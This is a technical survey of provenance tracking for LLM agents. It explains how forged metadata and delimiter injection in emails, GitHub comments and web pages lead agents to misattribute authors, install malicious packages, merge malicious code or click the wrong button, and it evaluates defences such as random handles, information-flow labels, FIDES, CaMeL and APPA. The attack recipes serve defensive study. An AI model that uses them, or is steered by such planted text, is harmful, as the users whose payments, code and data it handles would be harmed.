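Knowing the origin of a statement still makes someone answerable for it. If wrong bank details arrive from a supplier's authenticated address, the company knows whom to call and can treat later messages from that address with more suspicion. Ordinary code can also use the origin to apply a rule without deciding what is true. For example, the runtime could hold any change of bank details that comes from outside the company until an employee phones the supplier on the number in the contract.

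Schlichtkrull's experiment suggests that information about a source can also improve the model's own judgment. He gave 19 models 60 invented scenarios in which a search had returned a misleading document, and asked whether to include it in a summary for the user. Without help, the models included 62% to 98% of these documents. A warning about the source's reliability cut the range to between 0% and 50%, and for every model it worked better than a fact-check of the claim. GPT-4.1, for instance, included 90% of the documents without help, 45% with the fact-check and 25% with the warning.

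The warning contained more information than a provenance record does, because someone had already investigated the source and found it unreliable. The measure also doesn't count how many good documents a warned model would reject. A new domain or account has no history to warn about, and attackers can create as many as they like. Accountability works better for sources with a reputation to lose, so trusting a short list of known sources is safer than blocking known bad ones.

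### Dishonest tool servers

This assumes that the tool's reports are accurate. If the company reads its mail through another firm's tool server, and that server is malicious or compromised, S3 can arrive with the supplier's real address as the sender. The runtime's own observations are still correct, but they establish only that this server returned these bytes at this time. The author field in the record should therefore read "reported by the mail tool", and no later step should mark the author as verified.

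The runtime can check some of these reports. If the server passes on the raw email, the runtime can verify the DKIM signature, which the server can't forge for the supplier's domain. The server could still hide messages or return an old one. A direct connection to the mail service removes the other firm from the path, which may be worth the extra work for payments. For public web pages, the runtime can fetch the page again by another route and compare the hashes, though these can also differ for harmless reasons such as changing advertisements.

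*VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes Web Proofs, which use a third-party notary to certify the data exchanged over a TLS connection. They let outsiders check what a server sent without trusting the company that runs the agent, at an overhead of roughly two to five times. The design assumes that the remote server behaves correctly, so it can't detect a false sender field, but it would stop the tool's operator from later denying that its server had sent one.

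## Showing sources to the model without letting text forge them

An accurate provenance record can lose its effect once the runtime shows the item to the model. The runtime has to turn the supplier's email S3 into text to put it into the context, often using JSON, which puts names and values in quotation marks and groups each item's fields inside braces. The sender, which the mail service set, and the body, which the attacker wrote, are then in the same stream of tokens with only punctuation between them.

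An attacker can also type the punctuation that marks where an email begins and ends. Suppose the body of S3 contains characters that look like the end of one email and the start of another, with the supplier's genuine address as the second sender. The mail tool escapes the quotation marks in the body by putting a backslash before each one to mark it as ordinary text. A parser, which applies the rules of the format exactly, finds one email with a strange body. The model may still mistake it for two emails and tell the employee that the supplier confirmed account 9052 from its usual address, even though the provenance store correctly records a single email.

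Choi and colleagues call this technique probabilistic delimiter injection in their July 2026 study. Delimiters are the characters that separate one part of the data from the next. Older attacks such as SQL injection, which inserts commands into a database query, only work if the attacker's delimiters exactly match the ones the parser recognises. But a language model infers structure from patterns, so delimiters that only roughly match can be enough.

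The study divides an agent's data into two parts. Trusted data, T, is whatever the tool or the agent generates itself, such as the field names, the sender, the message number and the name of the tool. Untrusted data, U, is whatever an outsider can write, such as the subject and body. If I stands for the instructions and A for the attacker's text inside U, agent data injection succeeds when the model responds as if A belonged to T:

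LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T + A, U))

An instruction injection succeeds when the model treats the attacker's text as part of its instructions, and the agent then works on the attacker's task. In agent data injection, the agent keeps working on the user's task but misidentifies the source of some of the data it uses, so defences that look for planted commands or departures from the task have little to detect.

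### Why models misread who wrote what

The software around the model marks the start and end of each message with special tokens, which text from a user or tool can't forge even if it contains the same characters. A model could therefore tell whether a message came from the user, a tool or itself by looking back to the last special token.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested whether models do this. They asked models whether the message containing a certain phrase was a tool result. Some conversations had misleading content, such as a tool result containing text that read like a user's request. Others had random text surrounded by imitation special tokens. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation tokens did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content. In ordinary training data, style, formatting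 and special tokens all indicate the same source, so a model can learn to rely on any combination of them.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found the same weakness inside four open models, where the style of a text affected the network more than its role tag did. They trained simple classifiers to read a message's role from the network's internal activity, using identical web text under different role tags so that only the tags differed. When they then put real user messages under a tool tag, the classifiers still gave these, on average, a 76–88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool output.

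Training a model against one kind of forgery gives little protection against another. Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content, and it still failed on imitations of its own special tokens. Training it on imitation tokens did not make it more resistant to misleading content.

Even a model that used special tokens perfectly would have trouble with S3. The tokens separate messages, but a tool result containing five emails is usually a single message, so the model has only ordinary punctuation to tell one email from the next.

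*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that models that represent all text the same way can't reliably recover its origin, and that no finite amount of training can fully prevent prompt injection in them. This would rule out a guarantee but not low failure rates, so measuring those rates still matters.

### The forged maintainer

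Developers of open-source software discuss errors in public GitHub threads, where anyone can comment. A developer with the same error may ask a coding agent to apply the fix that the project's maintainer suggested. Limiting the request to the maintainer's fix is a sensible precaution, but it depends entirely on the agent correctly identifying who wrote each comment. The agent's tool returns each comment with its author's name and role, and Choi and colleagues found that agents normally refuse to run a command from an unknown commenter.

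The researchers then posted a comment containing text formatted to look like a second comment in the tool's output, with a maintainer listed as its author. The fake comment recommended installing a malicious software package. The coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google) all attributed the advice to the maintainer and ran the install command. An attacker can learn the format by running the agent on their own computer and reading the tool output.

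The agents asked the user for approval first, but this didn't help much. In Claude Code's dialog, the package was described as "suggested by maintainer". The model had written that description after misreading the thread, so the user saw the attacker's claim in the safety check itself. If the runtime had taken the author's name from its own record, the dialog would have shown the real commenter.

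The same method worked on assistants connected to email. When the user asked who had sent a message, ChatGPT and Claude named the forged sender. On Slack, Claude Code attributed an ordinary member's text to the channel's administrator.

Planted text can also forge the record of what the agent has done. In another test, the description of a proposed code change contained a fake tool call and a fake result showing a harmless change. The three coding agents took this for a review they had already done and merged the real change, which was malicious. The same kind of forgery could lead an agent to report that it had checked the contract it cites when it never opened it. The runtime's log would contain no such call.

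Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports. The demonstrations show that the attacks can work on these products, but not how often.

### How often forged metadata works

To measure this, Choi and colleagues wrote 157 test cases. 112 used JSON data such as emails, calendar entries and GitHub comments, and 45 used descriptions of web pages. The questions were simple, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events there were. An attack counted as successful if the model returned the planted data.

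The six models date from August to December 2025: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Attacks succeeded in 31.3–43.3% of cases on JSON data and 33.3–100% on web-page data. The standard JSON attack worked even though its quotation marks were escaped. With GPT-5.2, it succeeded in 41.8% of cases, and replacing the quotation marks with dollar signs only lowered that to 38.8%. Completeness mattered more, as a fake item with all its fields succeeded far more often than loose fake fields, which succeeded in only 11.8–20.0% of cases.

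The researchers also ran 108 attacks using planted metadata on a GPT-5.2 agent in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. Without added defences, 49.1% succeeded, compared with only 0.2% of 935 ordinary instruction injections. The model was therefore still badly exposed to planted metadata, despite being well trained against planted commands.

Existing defences varied widely:

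- An input filter that classifies text as an attack or not left the success rate at 50.0%. It detected none of the 108 attacks.
- An output check, in which another model judges whether the agent's actions fit the user's request, gave 45.4%. It sent 14 attacks to a human reviewer, but gave the right reason for only one of them.
- Plan-then-execute, in which the agent fixes its steps before reading outside data, gave 40.7%. The plan survives, but the attacker can still supply the values it uses.
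- Action policies, which limit the tools and arguments an agent may use, gave 22.2% and cost about five percentage points of benign utility (81.4% against 86.5%). They worked where a rule happened to cover the corrupted value.

These models are now about a year old, and there seems to be no published retest of forged metadata on newer ones. The closest is an October 2026 study by Edelman and colleagues, which put fake user messages inside tool results and measured how often models carried out the tasks in them, compared with the same tasks from the real user. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of the planted tasks and 28.6% of the user's, and GPT-5.4 carried out 47.8% and 49.8%. Both therefore followed the fake messages about as often as real ones. Claude Opus 4.8 did better, following the fake messages less often than the real ones (22.0% and 34.8%). The study let the attacker insert text without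 any escaping, which some real tools would not allow. The results make it unlikely that newer models are free of the problem, but they don't give a rate for forged senders or authors.

Any such failure rate may also change a lot when a company switches models, even if its own code stays the same. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), a paper on keeping different customers' data apart, tested identical planted requests on several models. Versions of GPT-5.6 refused all 30, while earlier GPT configurations complied with 18 of 36.

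### What a map outside the model protects

Source handles are meant to avoid this dependence on the model, because only the runtime decides what each handle refers to. Web agents already use this design, and Choi and colleagues found a gap in it.

When a web agent reads a page, a tool gives the model a short summary that numbers every button and piece of text. The agent keeps a separate map from these numbers to the page's real elements. To click a button, the model gives its number and the agent looks it up. The model never sees the map, and nothing on the page can change it.

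An attacker can still write a product review. In the test, a review contained text that looked like another line of the page summary, listing a "Read More" button under the number of the real "Buy Now" button. The user had asked for a summary of the reviews, so the model chose to read more and gave that number. The agent looked it up correctly and clicked "Buy Now". The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. All three numbered elements in order, so the attacker could predict the number. Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation but didn't name the button.

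An outside map keeps an attacker from changing which source a handle points to, but the attacker can still cause the model to cite the wrong handle. In the supplier example, suppose the contract's handle is simply S2. The attacker can add a line to the email that imitates the runtime's format and presents the account ending in 9052 as the content of S2. If the model treats that line as genuine, it gives the wrong account number and cites S2. This is citation laundering, even though the link correctly opens the real contract.

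The runtime can narrow the model's options before it chooses. If the developer wants only the maintainer's advice, code can select comments by the author field and pass on nothing else, so the forged comment never enters the context. *The Stochastic Deputy* supports this approach. When its planted request was worded like ordinary business, some models declined, but all 26 attempts that models made went through because the interface allowed the selection. Filtering only works if the rule is clear in advance, so it doesn't help an agent that has to read three conflicting sources to compare them.

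### Random handles and field names

ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the web attack because it gave each element a random identifier. The attacker could imitate the format but couldn't predict the identifier of the "Buy Now" button.

Choi and colleagues tested this defence on both kinds of data. On web pages, they replaced the element numbers with six random characters. In JSON, they added six random characters to the field names, so that "name" became something like "name_f7x9k2", and instructed the model to trust only fields with the right ending. They also tested removing delimiters from untrusted text. The ranges in the table cover the six models.

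| Defence | Attack success, JSON | Benign utility, JSON | Attack success, web pages | Benign utility, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3–43.3% | 81.2–84.8% | 33.3–100% | 97.8–100% |
| Random identifiers, attacker doesn't guess | 0–3.0% | 74.1–83.9% | 0% | 97.8–100% |
| Random identifiers, attacker guesses correctly | 0–3.0% | 74.1–83.9% | 60.0–100% | 97.8–100% |
| Delimiters removed | 0–3.0% | 67.9–72.3% | 0–26.7% | 67.2–80.6% |

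On web pages, the protection depends entirely on secrecy. For four of the six models, the attack succeeded more often after a correct guess than with no defence. On JSON, the success rate stayed near zero even after a correct guess. The study doesn't explain this, though the added instruction may be part of the reason.

On the AgentDojo tasks, random field names reduced attack success from 49.1% to 28.7%, with benign utility at 83.3%. Most of the remaining successful attacks were on tasks that use a whole list. For example, if the user asks for the total of all transactions, the model may include a fake one even though its field names have the wrong ending. Code can avoid this by computing counts and totals from the tool's original output.

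A handle has six characters, each a lowercase letter or a digit, so there are 36^6 = 2,176,782,336 possible handles. A single guess at the contract's handle has about a one in 2.2 billion chance of being right. An email with a thousand different guesses raises the chance to about one in 2.2 million. If the context holds 50 items and a match with any of them would help the attacker, the same email has about a one in 44,000 chance.

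These odds only hold if the handle is secret when the attacker writes the text. If the contract always had the same handle, the attacker could find it in a forwarded answer or an exported log and put it in the next email, so the runtime should issue fresh handles for each run from a cryptographically secure random generator. It shouldn't derive them from the content, because anyone can compute the hash of a public page. During a run, handles should stay out of search queries and web requests, since an attacker's server could read one and return a page that uses it.

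Random handles also help catch accidental copying errors. If the model miscopies S2 as S3, it produces a valid citation of the wrong source. A wrong character in a random handle almost always produces a handle the runtime never issued, so code can reject it.

But keeping handles secret doesn't stop an attacker from persuading the model to cite the wrong source, because the model sees the contract's real handle beside the contract and the attacker can refer to the contract by name. An email that contains no handle but claims to match the signed contract might still lead the model to cite the contract. In Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, four copied words led to a citation of the wrong article, also without a handle.

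### Removing delimiters and separating readers

Removing delimiters, the usual remedy for SQL injection, is a poor fit for language models. So many characters can imitate delimiters that the filter has to remove quotation marks, brackets and similar characters everywhere. This damages web addresses, file paths and other content the agent needs, and benign utility on web pages fell from at least 97.8% to between 67.2% and 80.6%. A company might accept this damage in a narrow field such as a supplier's name. Later checks can still use the original text in the provenance store.

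The runtime can instead give the model each source in a separate call. In the supplier example, one call receives only the database entry, another only the contract and a third only the email. The runtime then attaches S3's handle, in code, to whatever the third call returns. Even if the email contains a perfect imitation of the contract and its handle, the result still gets S3's handle rather than S2's. The model no longer chooses the handle for the extracted value, although a later step that combines the three results still could.

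*SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested a version of this in a question-answering system, against poisoned documents rather than forged metadata. The model answered from each retrieved passage separately, and code took the majority answer. With five passages, attack success fell from 57.5% to 38.2%, and with ten it fell to 31.4%. Adding two changes to the search step reduced it to 25.6% with five passages and 21.3% with ten, but responses took six and eleven times as long, respectively. Voting works only if honest sources outnumber the attacker's, and it would be the wrong rule for bank details, where one signed contract should outweigh any number of emails. For attribution, keeping the separate answers and showing where they conflict is more useful.

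A separate reader can still misread its own item and return the forged sender from inside S3. Limiting what it may return reduces the damage. *L3M* (2026), a design for running agents, gives an untrusted page to a fresh model with no access to files or the network, and asks it one question. Code accepts only three one-word replies, fixed in advance. Each call can therefore pass at most log2(3), or about 1.6, bits of the attacker's influence to the main agent, provided the timing and any failures reveal nothing more. This would work for checking whether an email announces a change of bank details, but not for summarising the email. When a reader has to return free text or an account number, the system has to record that the value came from S3, as designs such as CaMeL do.

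### Giving the network the origin directly

All these remedies either describe origin to the model in text or keep the sources apart. Another approach changes the network so that it receives the origin through a channel that text can't alter. An early design, *ASIDE* (2025), rotates the internal representation of every data token by 90 degrees, so the same word has a different representation in a document than in an instruction. This separates data from instructions, but it doesn't separate one document from another.

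*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, September 2026) proposed Provenance-Aware Transformers, which allow more than two classes. The application gives every token a ring number. Ring 0 is for the developer's instructions, ring 1 for the model's own output, ring 2 for the user's text and other trusted content, and ring 3 for untrusted outside data.

The ring affects the network in two places. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The new design adds a learned embedding for the ring:

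x = E(token) + α · E(ring)

The learned factor α controls how strong the origin signal is, so that later processing doesn't drown it out. The ring also affects attention, the step in which the network decides how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Normally this depends on a score computed from the two tokens' content. The design adds a number B that depends only on their rings:

score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √d + B(ring of i, ring of j)

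Here q and k are token representations of length d. Training starts with B strongly negative where the model's output or the user's text would attend to ring 3, and zero everywhere else. The network converts scores to weights with an exponential function, so a value of −10, for example, would divide a token's weight by about 22,000 relative to the others. An email's wording has no effect on which ring it is in.

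Zhang and colleagues tested the design on four open models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. In three sets of attacks unlike those in training, at most 0.05% succeeded, compared with up to 17.8% against models that had the same final training but none of the new parts. Most of the protection came from the attention term, since setting it to zero after training raised the success rate to between 8% and 98%, depending on the model and test. Against Llama-3-8B, an attack that used the model's own weights to search for effective wording succeeded in 1.4% of cases, down from 50.7%.

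The training data makes these results look better than they would be in practice. In the training examples, only the planted sentence was in ring 3, and the document around it was in ring 2. A runtime can't identify which sentence an attacker wrote. It can label comments by different authors separately if it has a record for each, but it has to put all of S3 in ring 3. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model then also suppresses legitimate content there. Their utility test doesn't measure this loss, because it uses general requests without untrusted documents. In that test, a judge preferred the new models' answers to the originals' in 42.7–60.9% of comparisons, where 50% means equal quality.

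Adopting the design requires access to the model's weights, as well as software that passes a ring along with every token. Zhang and colleagues first trained each model on 105,000 ordinary examples to adapt it to the new parts, then on 60,200 examples that taught it to ignore ring 3. They used eight 80 GB A100 graphics processors. Skipping the first stage barely affected security but lowered the preference rate to 17.8–29.4%. A company that uses a closed model through its provider can't do any of this, and someone would have to repeat the training for every new model.

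Edelman and colleagues use the network's internals less invasively. They trained a classifier to estimate which role the network's activity represents for each message, and flagged any mismatch with the true role, which the runtime already knows. In their tests, this separated forged from clean messages almost perfectly without retraining the model. Asking the model who wrote each passage was less reliable, because the attacker could include an instruction to answer falsely. The classifier needs access to the network's internals and detects only text that imitates another role. This version would miss an email with a forged sender, because real and forged emails both have the role of tool output.

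Neither design has been tested on citations. The rings in Provenance-Aware Transformers don't identify individual sources, so the database entry and the contract would both be in ring 2. A developer could try one ring per source, since the number of rings is adjustable, but training a model to ignore a ring conflicts with citing text from it. A good answer to the employee gives the account ending in 4417 and mentions that an outside email announced a different one. A model trained to ignore ring 3 would probably give the right number but leave out the email.

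## Carrying source labels through steps, summaries and hand-offs

The source handle S3 identifies the supplier's email while the email is in the context. But the agent also writes notes, drafts and search queries that later steps read. If a note contains the account number ending in 9052 and a later step reads only the note, the number looks like the agent's own finding. The runtime has to connect the note to S3 without asking the model where the number came from.

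Information-flow control, which computer security researchers developed in the 1970s, can carry source labels through an agent's steps. The runtime attaches a label to every item of data. When a step produces a new item, code computes its label from the labels of everything the step read. Before an item reaches an action or the user, code checks its label against a rule and allows or blocks it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts this with a sandbox, which controls whether an agent can read some data but not what happens to the data afterwards.

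For attribution, the natural label is a set of provenance records, and an output takes the union of its inputs' labels:

label(output) = label(input 1) ∪ label(input 2) ∪ … ∪ label(input n)

In an ordinary program, you can often see that an output depends on only some of the inputs. A language model mixes everything in its context, so the runtime has to treat every word of the output as possibly affected by any input.

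Security labels follow the same principle but combine differently. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one document that users A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read. Only B and C may read a text derived from both. A simple trust label becomes "untrusted" if any input is untrusted. A runtime can keep several kinds of label side by side, because the method only requires the labels to form a lattice, meaning that any two labels have a definite combination at least as restrictive as each of them.

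### One email through three steps

Suppose the employee asks the agent to update the supplier's file and prepare the next payment.

| Step | The model reads | The model writes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract S2 and email S3 | A note: "Contract runs to 2027. Payments go to the account ending in 9052." | {S2, S3} |
| 2 | The note and database entry S1 | A draft payment to 9052 | {S1, S2, S3} |
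| 3 | The draft | A request to call the payment tool | {S1, S2, S3} |

After step 1, the runtime removes the contract and the email from the context to save space. The note doesn't mention an email, so a person reading the context at step 2 would find only a database entry and the agent's own summary. The label still contains S3 because the runtime stores it outside the text, where the model's output can't shorten it. Before running the payment tool, code looks up the three records and finds that S3 came from outside the company. It stops the call because a rule bars outside sources from contributing to a payment. If the agent had been answering a question instead, the interface could have listed S3 as a possible source of the number.

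The label doesn't establish that 9052 came from S3. If the model had ignored the email and drafted a payment to 4417, the draft would have had the same label and the code would have stopped it too.

### How FIDES tracks labels and hides text

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, divides the agent into a planner, which proposes the next action, and a loop of ordinary code, which carries it out. It puts labels on messages, actions, tool arguments, tool results and stored variables, and can label single fields within a result. A model's response takes the combined label of the conversation and the tool descriptions it was based on. For a tool result, the rule is

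label(result) = label(call) ⊔ labels(arguments) ⊔ labels(data the tool read)

where ⊔ stands for whichever combination the kind of label requires. The loop puts the same label on anything the tool writes. This matters if the agent can edit the accounts database. When it copies 9052 into the supplier's entry, S3 has to be added to the entry's label. Otherwise the next agent can cite the accounts database for the attacker's number, and the database will support the claim.

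The researchers give two basic policies. A consequential call, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the call and its arguments are trusted. A call that sends data out may go ahead only if every recipient has permission to read that data.

With these policies alone, one outside email would make the whole conversation untrusted and block most further actions. FIDES avoids this by hiding text from the model. If a tool returns a field with a more restrictive label than the conversation's, the planner stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For S3, the model could see the sender address set by the mail service, but only a name such as "#read_emails_0.body" in place of the body. The model can pass this name to another tool, and code then fills in the content and its label.

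If the agent needs to know what the variable contains, it can open the variable, but this makes the rest of the conversation untrusted. It can also ask a quarantined model, which is a separate model without tools. The answer goes into a new variable with the combined label. The planner can restrict the answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no. FIDES records the format in the label, so a policy can let a yes or no from an untrusted email affect an action but block free text. Even a one-word answer comes from S3, so a runtime that also tracks sources should keep S3 in the answer's label.

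The quarantined model's answer can be wrong even when every label is correct. Costa and colleagues describe an agent that summarises three emails and sends the summary to a colleague. One of the emails could contain instructions to leave the summary empty. If the model followed them, the colleague would learn nothing from the other two emails, even though the labels were correct.

### Where FIDES enforces its rules

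*SPA* describes FIDES as checking each tool call and blocking those that break the policy, and Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) write in *APPA* that FIDES gates tool calls deterministically. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) instead claim, in a study of agents that leak private data, *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, that the model itself performs all policy enforcement in FIDES. If that were true, an attacker who confused the model could also switch off the rules.

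The pseudocode in the FIDES paper shows that Shim and colleagues are wrong on this point. When the planner proposes a tool call, the loop checks the call and its labels against the policy, and runs the tool only if the call passes. No model takes part in that check. The model chooses which variables to open, and a poor choice can make the conversation untrusted and the task impossible, but it can't make the loop run a forbidden call. Shim and colleagues left FIDES out of their experiments.

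Costa and colleagues' measurements agree with the pseudocode. They ran FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 succeeded against FIDES, where the model could still open the hidden variables and follow the instructions it found there. With the checks on, no injections succeeded.

That result covers the agent's actions better than its answers. By default, FIDES treats replies to the user as harmless and doesn't check them, although a developer can extend the check to them. The researchers also excluded some attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful, including those that altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking data. An answer that gave the attacker's account number or cited the wrong source would belong to this group.

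### CaMeL against forged metadata

CaMeL, another system from 2025, separates the plan from the data more strictly. One model writes a program from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted material. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks a policy before each tool call. For the supplier question, the program might fetch the three items, use the second model to extract the account number from each, and compare the results. S3 can't add a step, because the program is finished before the system reads the email.

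Choi and colleagues tested three versions of CaMeL on GPT-5.2 using their 108 attacks that forge metadata. They extended CaMeL's policies to cover the final answer as well as tool calls, which makes the test more relevant to attribution than most.

Without any policies, 25.0% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 49.1% against an undefended agent. Forged fields caused the second model to extract the attacker's values, and the program used them as planned.

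The normal mode adds tracking and policies, but attacks still succeeded in 23.1% of cases, only two fewer out of 108. The researchers traced this to the extraction step. When the second model extracted a value from a tool result, the software didn't copy the label to the new value, so the policies treated it as clean. They concluded this was an implementation bug and reported it to CaMeL's developers.

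The strict mode stopped every attack. It also tracks implicit flows, in which data affects a result through a decision. For example, a program might pay one account if an email mentions a change of bank and another if it doesn't. The email then determines which account is paid, even though neither account number comes from it. Benign utility was 36.5% (35 of 96 tasks) in strict mode, compared with 86.5% (83 tasks) for the undefended agent. The test doesn't show how the normal mode would perform with the bug fixed.

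Implicit flows can leak private information in practice. In an attack by Shim and colleagues, an outsider sends the agent a page of true and false statements about someone's private affairs and asks it to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the statements it leaves reveal what is true. On an agent with live Gmail and Notion connections, the attack leaked 34.7% of the private items under a defence that relies on the model's judgment. It leaked none under FLOWSEAL, the researchers' own system, in which code intercepts each outgoing call and an isolated model compares the proposed output with the protected records.

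### When every sentence has every label

After an agent has read twenty documents in one context, the union rule attaches all twenty labels to every later sentence. This is safe for access control, because the company can withhold the answer from anyone who isn't allowed to read all twenty. But the labels are little use as citations, because a reader who wants to verify one account number would have to search all twenty documents, most of which may have nothing to do with it.

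In security tests, over-labelling shows up as legitimate tasks the agent can't complete. The table compares each system with a less protected version or agent. The tasks and models differ, so the rows can't be compared with one another.

| System, test and model | Compared with | Successful attacks | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Basic agent without checks | 152 → 0 | 70.0–98.8% → 41.0–59.0%, depending on the environment |
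| CaMeL in strict mode, forged metadata, GPT-5.2 | Undefended agent | 49.1% → 0% | 86.5% → 36.5% |
| SPA, AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 nano | SPA without label checks | 0.4% → 0% | 53.0% → 29.0% |
| SPA, tasks split over several requests, GPT-5.4 nano | SPA without label checks | 0.3% → 0.2% | 62.5% → 35.3% |
| APPA, business tasks, three 2026 models | Permissive versions of APPA and FIDES | 30.0–39.5% → 0% | 90.0–92.5% → 88.0–90.0% |

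In *SPA*, a planner writes a complete plan for each request in a small language with six kinds of step. Before the agent does anything, code follows the labels through the plan, including those from conditions and loops, and rejects the plan if any step would break a rule. The planner gets no second attempt, because an attacker could exploit repeated corrections to steer it. In the AgentDojo test, the label check rejected about 53% of plans, usually because they passed a tool's output to an action that required trusted input. Many ordinary tasks require this. For example, an agent paying an invoice has to use a number from the invoice.

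Label checks added very little in that test, because only 0.4% of attacks succeeded without them. Writing the plan before reading any outside data had already stopped nearly all the attacks. To recover some utility, *SPA* suggests labelling single fields, setting requirements for each argument, and raising an item's trust level after an explicit check.

These changes would let more tasks through, but a citation also needs a short list of sources. The simplest way to keep the list short is to use *one call per document*, which also protects against forged handles. Each result then has a single label, and the labels stay precise as long as code combines the results, for example by placing them in a table. If a model rewrites twenty results as a report in a single call, the union rule puts all twenty labels on every sentence. A model that reads one document at a time also can't notice when two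 documents disagree, so they have to be compared later.

A runtime can also narrow the labels by measured influence. Costa and colleagues describe a method, developed by Siddiqui and others, that estimates which messages affected a response and then regenerates the response from those messages alone. The shorter label is dependable even if the estimate was poor, because the output of a new call that reads only three of twenty documents can't contain text from the other seventeen. The attacker's document can still affect which three remain, because the estimate depends on a response to all twenty. The new call might include S3 and omit the contract, for example. The log should therefore list all twenty as read, even if the answer cites only three. Neither FIDES nor APPA used this method in its tests, although both teams consider it compatible with their systems.

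APPA lets the agent open a *temporary branch*, a copy of the conversation in which it reads outside material. Reading the material changes the branch's label but not the main conversation's. Afterwards the agent discards the branch or returns a value from it. A returned value normally carries its label into the main conversation, unless it has passed an approved check, such as a form that accepts only bounded numbers, yes or no, and choices from a fixed list. The company can decide in advance to trust values that pass.

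APPA also helps the agent recover from a refusal. When code blocks a call, it lists the approved steps that would make the call acceptable, such as a manager's approval of that exact call. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of the business tasks, which covered 20 scenarios, with the full system, compared with 56.5% without the branches and 35.0% without the suggested remedies. On a second benchmark of 24 tasks, APPA's utility was lower, between 64.2% and 76.7%. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs across the two benchmarks. Kravchenko and colleagues note that the runs repeat a small number of tasks and use one policy for each system.

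A value that a branch returns as trusted could lose its citation. As Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge, a form limits the shape of a value but doesn't make it true. If the form has a field for the last four digits of an account, 9052 fits and can enter the main conversation as trusted. If the trust label were the only record of the number's origin, the link to S3 would be lost. The runtime should therefore keep the set of source records separate from the trust label, because a company's decision to trust a value more doesn't change where the value came from. FIDES could accommodate such a set, since its code accepts any labels that form a lattice, and sets combined by union do.

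### Context compaction

When a long task outgrows the context, the runtime has the model summarise the earlier steps, deletes the originals and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. If the runtime saves the summary as an ordinary message from the model, the earlier content loses all its source labels.

FLOWSEAL handles summaries correctly by registering each one as a derived record that inherits the restrictions of all its sources. To release a summary of two records, the agent needs permission for both. Applied to source labels, the same rule would preserve provenance but cause permanent over-labelling. A summary of forty steps would have the labels of everything the agent read in those steps, and because the summary stays in the context, every later sentence would have them too.

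The runtime can reduce this by compacting each source, or each small group of sources, into its own note in a separate call, and keeping the notes apart when it rebuilds the context. Code should copy exact figures, and the agent should be able to reopen the stored original. In the supplier example, the compacted context would then have one line giving 4417 from the contract and another giving 9052 from the email, each under its own handle. A single summary might merge them into one account number with no sign of a conflict.

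If a fake tool result has misled the model about what it has already checked, compaction may also repeat the mistake as fact in the summary and remove the planted text that caused it. Code can prevent this by listing past tool calls from the runtime's log and leaving the model to summarize only what those calls returned. There seem to be no published measurements of how often compaction drops or changes a source.

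### Long-term memory

Memory carries the same problem into later conversations. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS in which text in an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the app's memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. Memory is supposed to hold the user's own preferences, so the planted instructions gained the user's authority. If the memory entry had recorded the document or website as its source, code could have refused to treat it as a preference.

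*SPA* stores the value of each remembered result, its label and a description for the planner. The description gives the format of the result, what it means, why the agent wanted it and which request produced it. The planner writes the meaning and purpose before any tool runs, so text from a malicious invoice can't get into them. If the user says on Tuesday "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday", the planner finds the invoice by its description without reading the invoice itself. Code then retrieves the value and restores the label it had on Monday.

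These labels cover trust and confidentiality but don't name the sources. An entry that may later support a citation needs the following:

- the exact text or value, with a hash
- the permanent identifiers of all the provenance records behind it, because the handles shown to the model change with each run
- its trust and reader labels, including those of any condition that led the agent to store it
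- whether it is a copy, an extract or a summary, and which model call produced it
- the agent, the user's request and the time
- if the agent has edited or merged it, the earlier versions and their sources.

*SPA* tests memory by splitting AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five requests each. When the result a later request needed was in memory, the planner retrieved it in 89.9% of cases with label checks and 95.4% without, so the checks did little harm to retrieval. When the planner was shown the stored values directly, attack success rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%. The paper warns that its attack hardly tests delayed poisoning of memory, so these low rates are weak evidence of safety against it.

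Kravchenko and colleagues used stronger attacks on memory. They tested a version of FIDES with a policy they had written, which didn't check data passing from memory to the user. Under a system prompt that encouraged the model to follow instructions in the data, 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded. APPA allowed none, but under the ordinary prompt it completed only 71 of 150 memory runs, while the FIDES version completed all 150. Because of the encouraging prompt, 103 is higher than we should expect in a normal product, and the benchmark doesn't record whether an answer named the wrong source. However, a citation of a remembered fact would take the same unchecked path from memory to the user.

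### Messages between agents

When an agent passes part of a task to another agent, the reply can look like the second agent's own finding, although its text may come almost word for word from S3. The reply should take the combined label of everything in the second agent's context. The runtime has to send this label separately from the text, because a model could leave out a label written in the text, and an attacker's email could imitate one.

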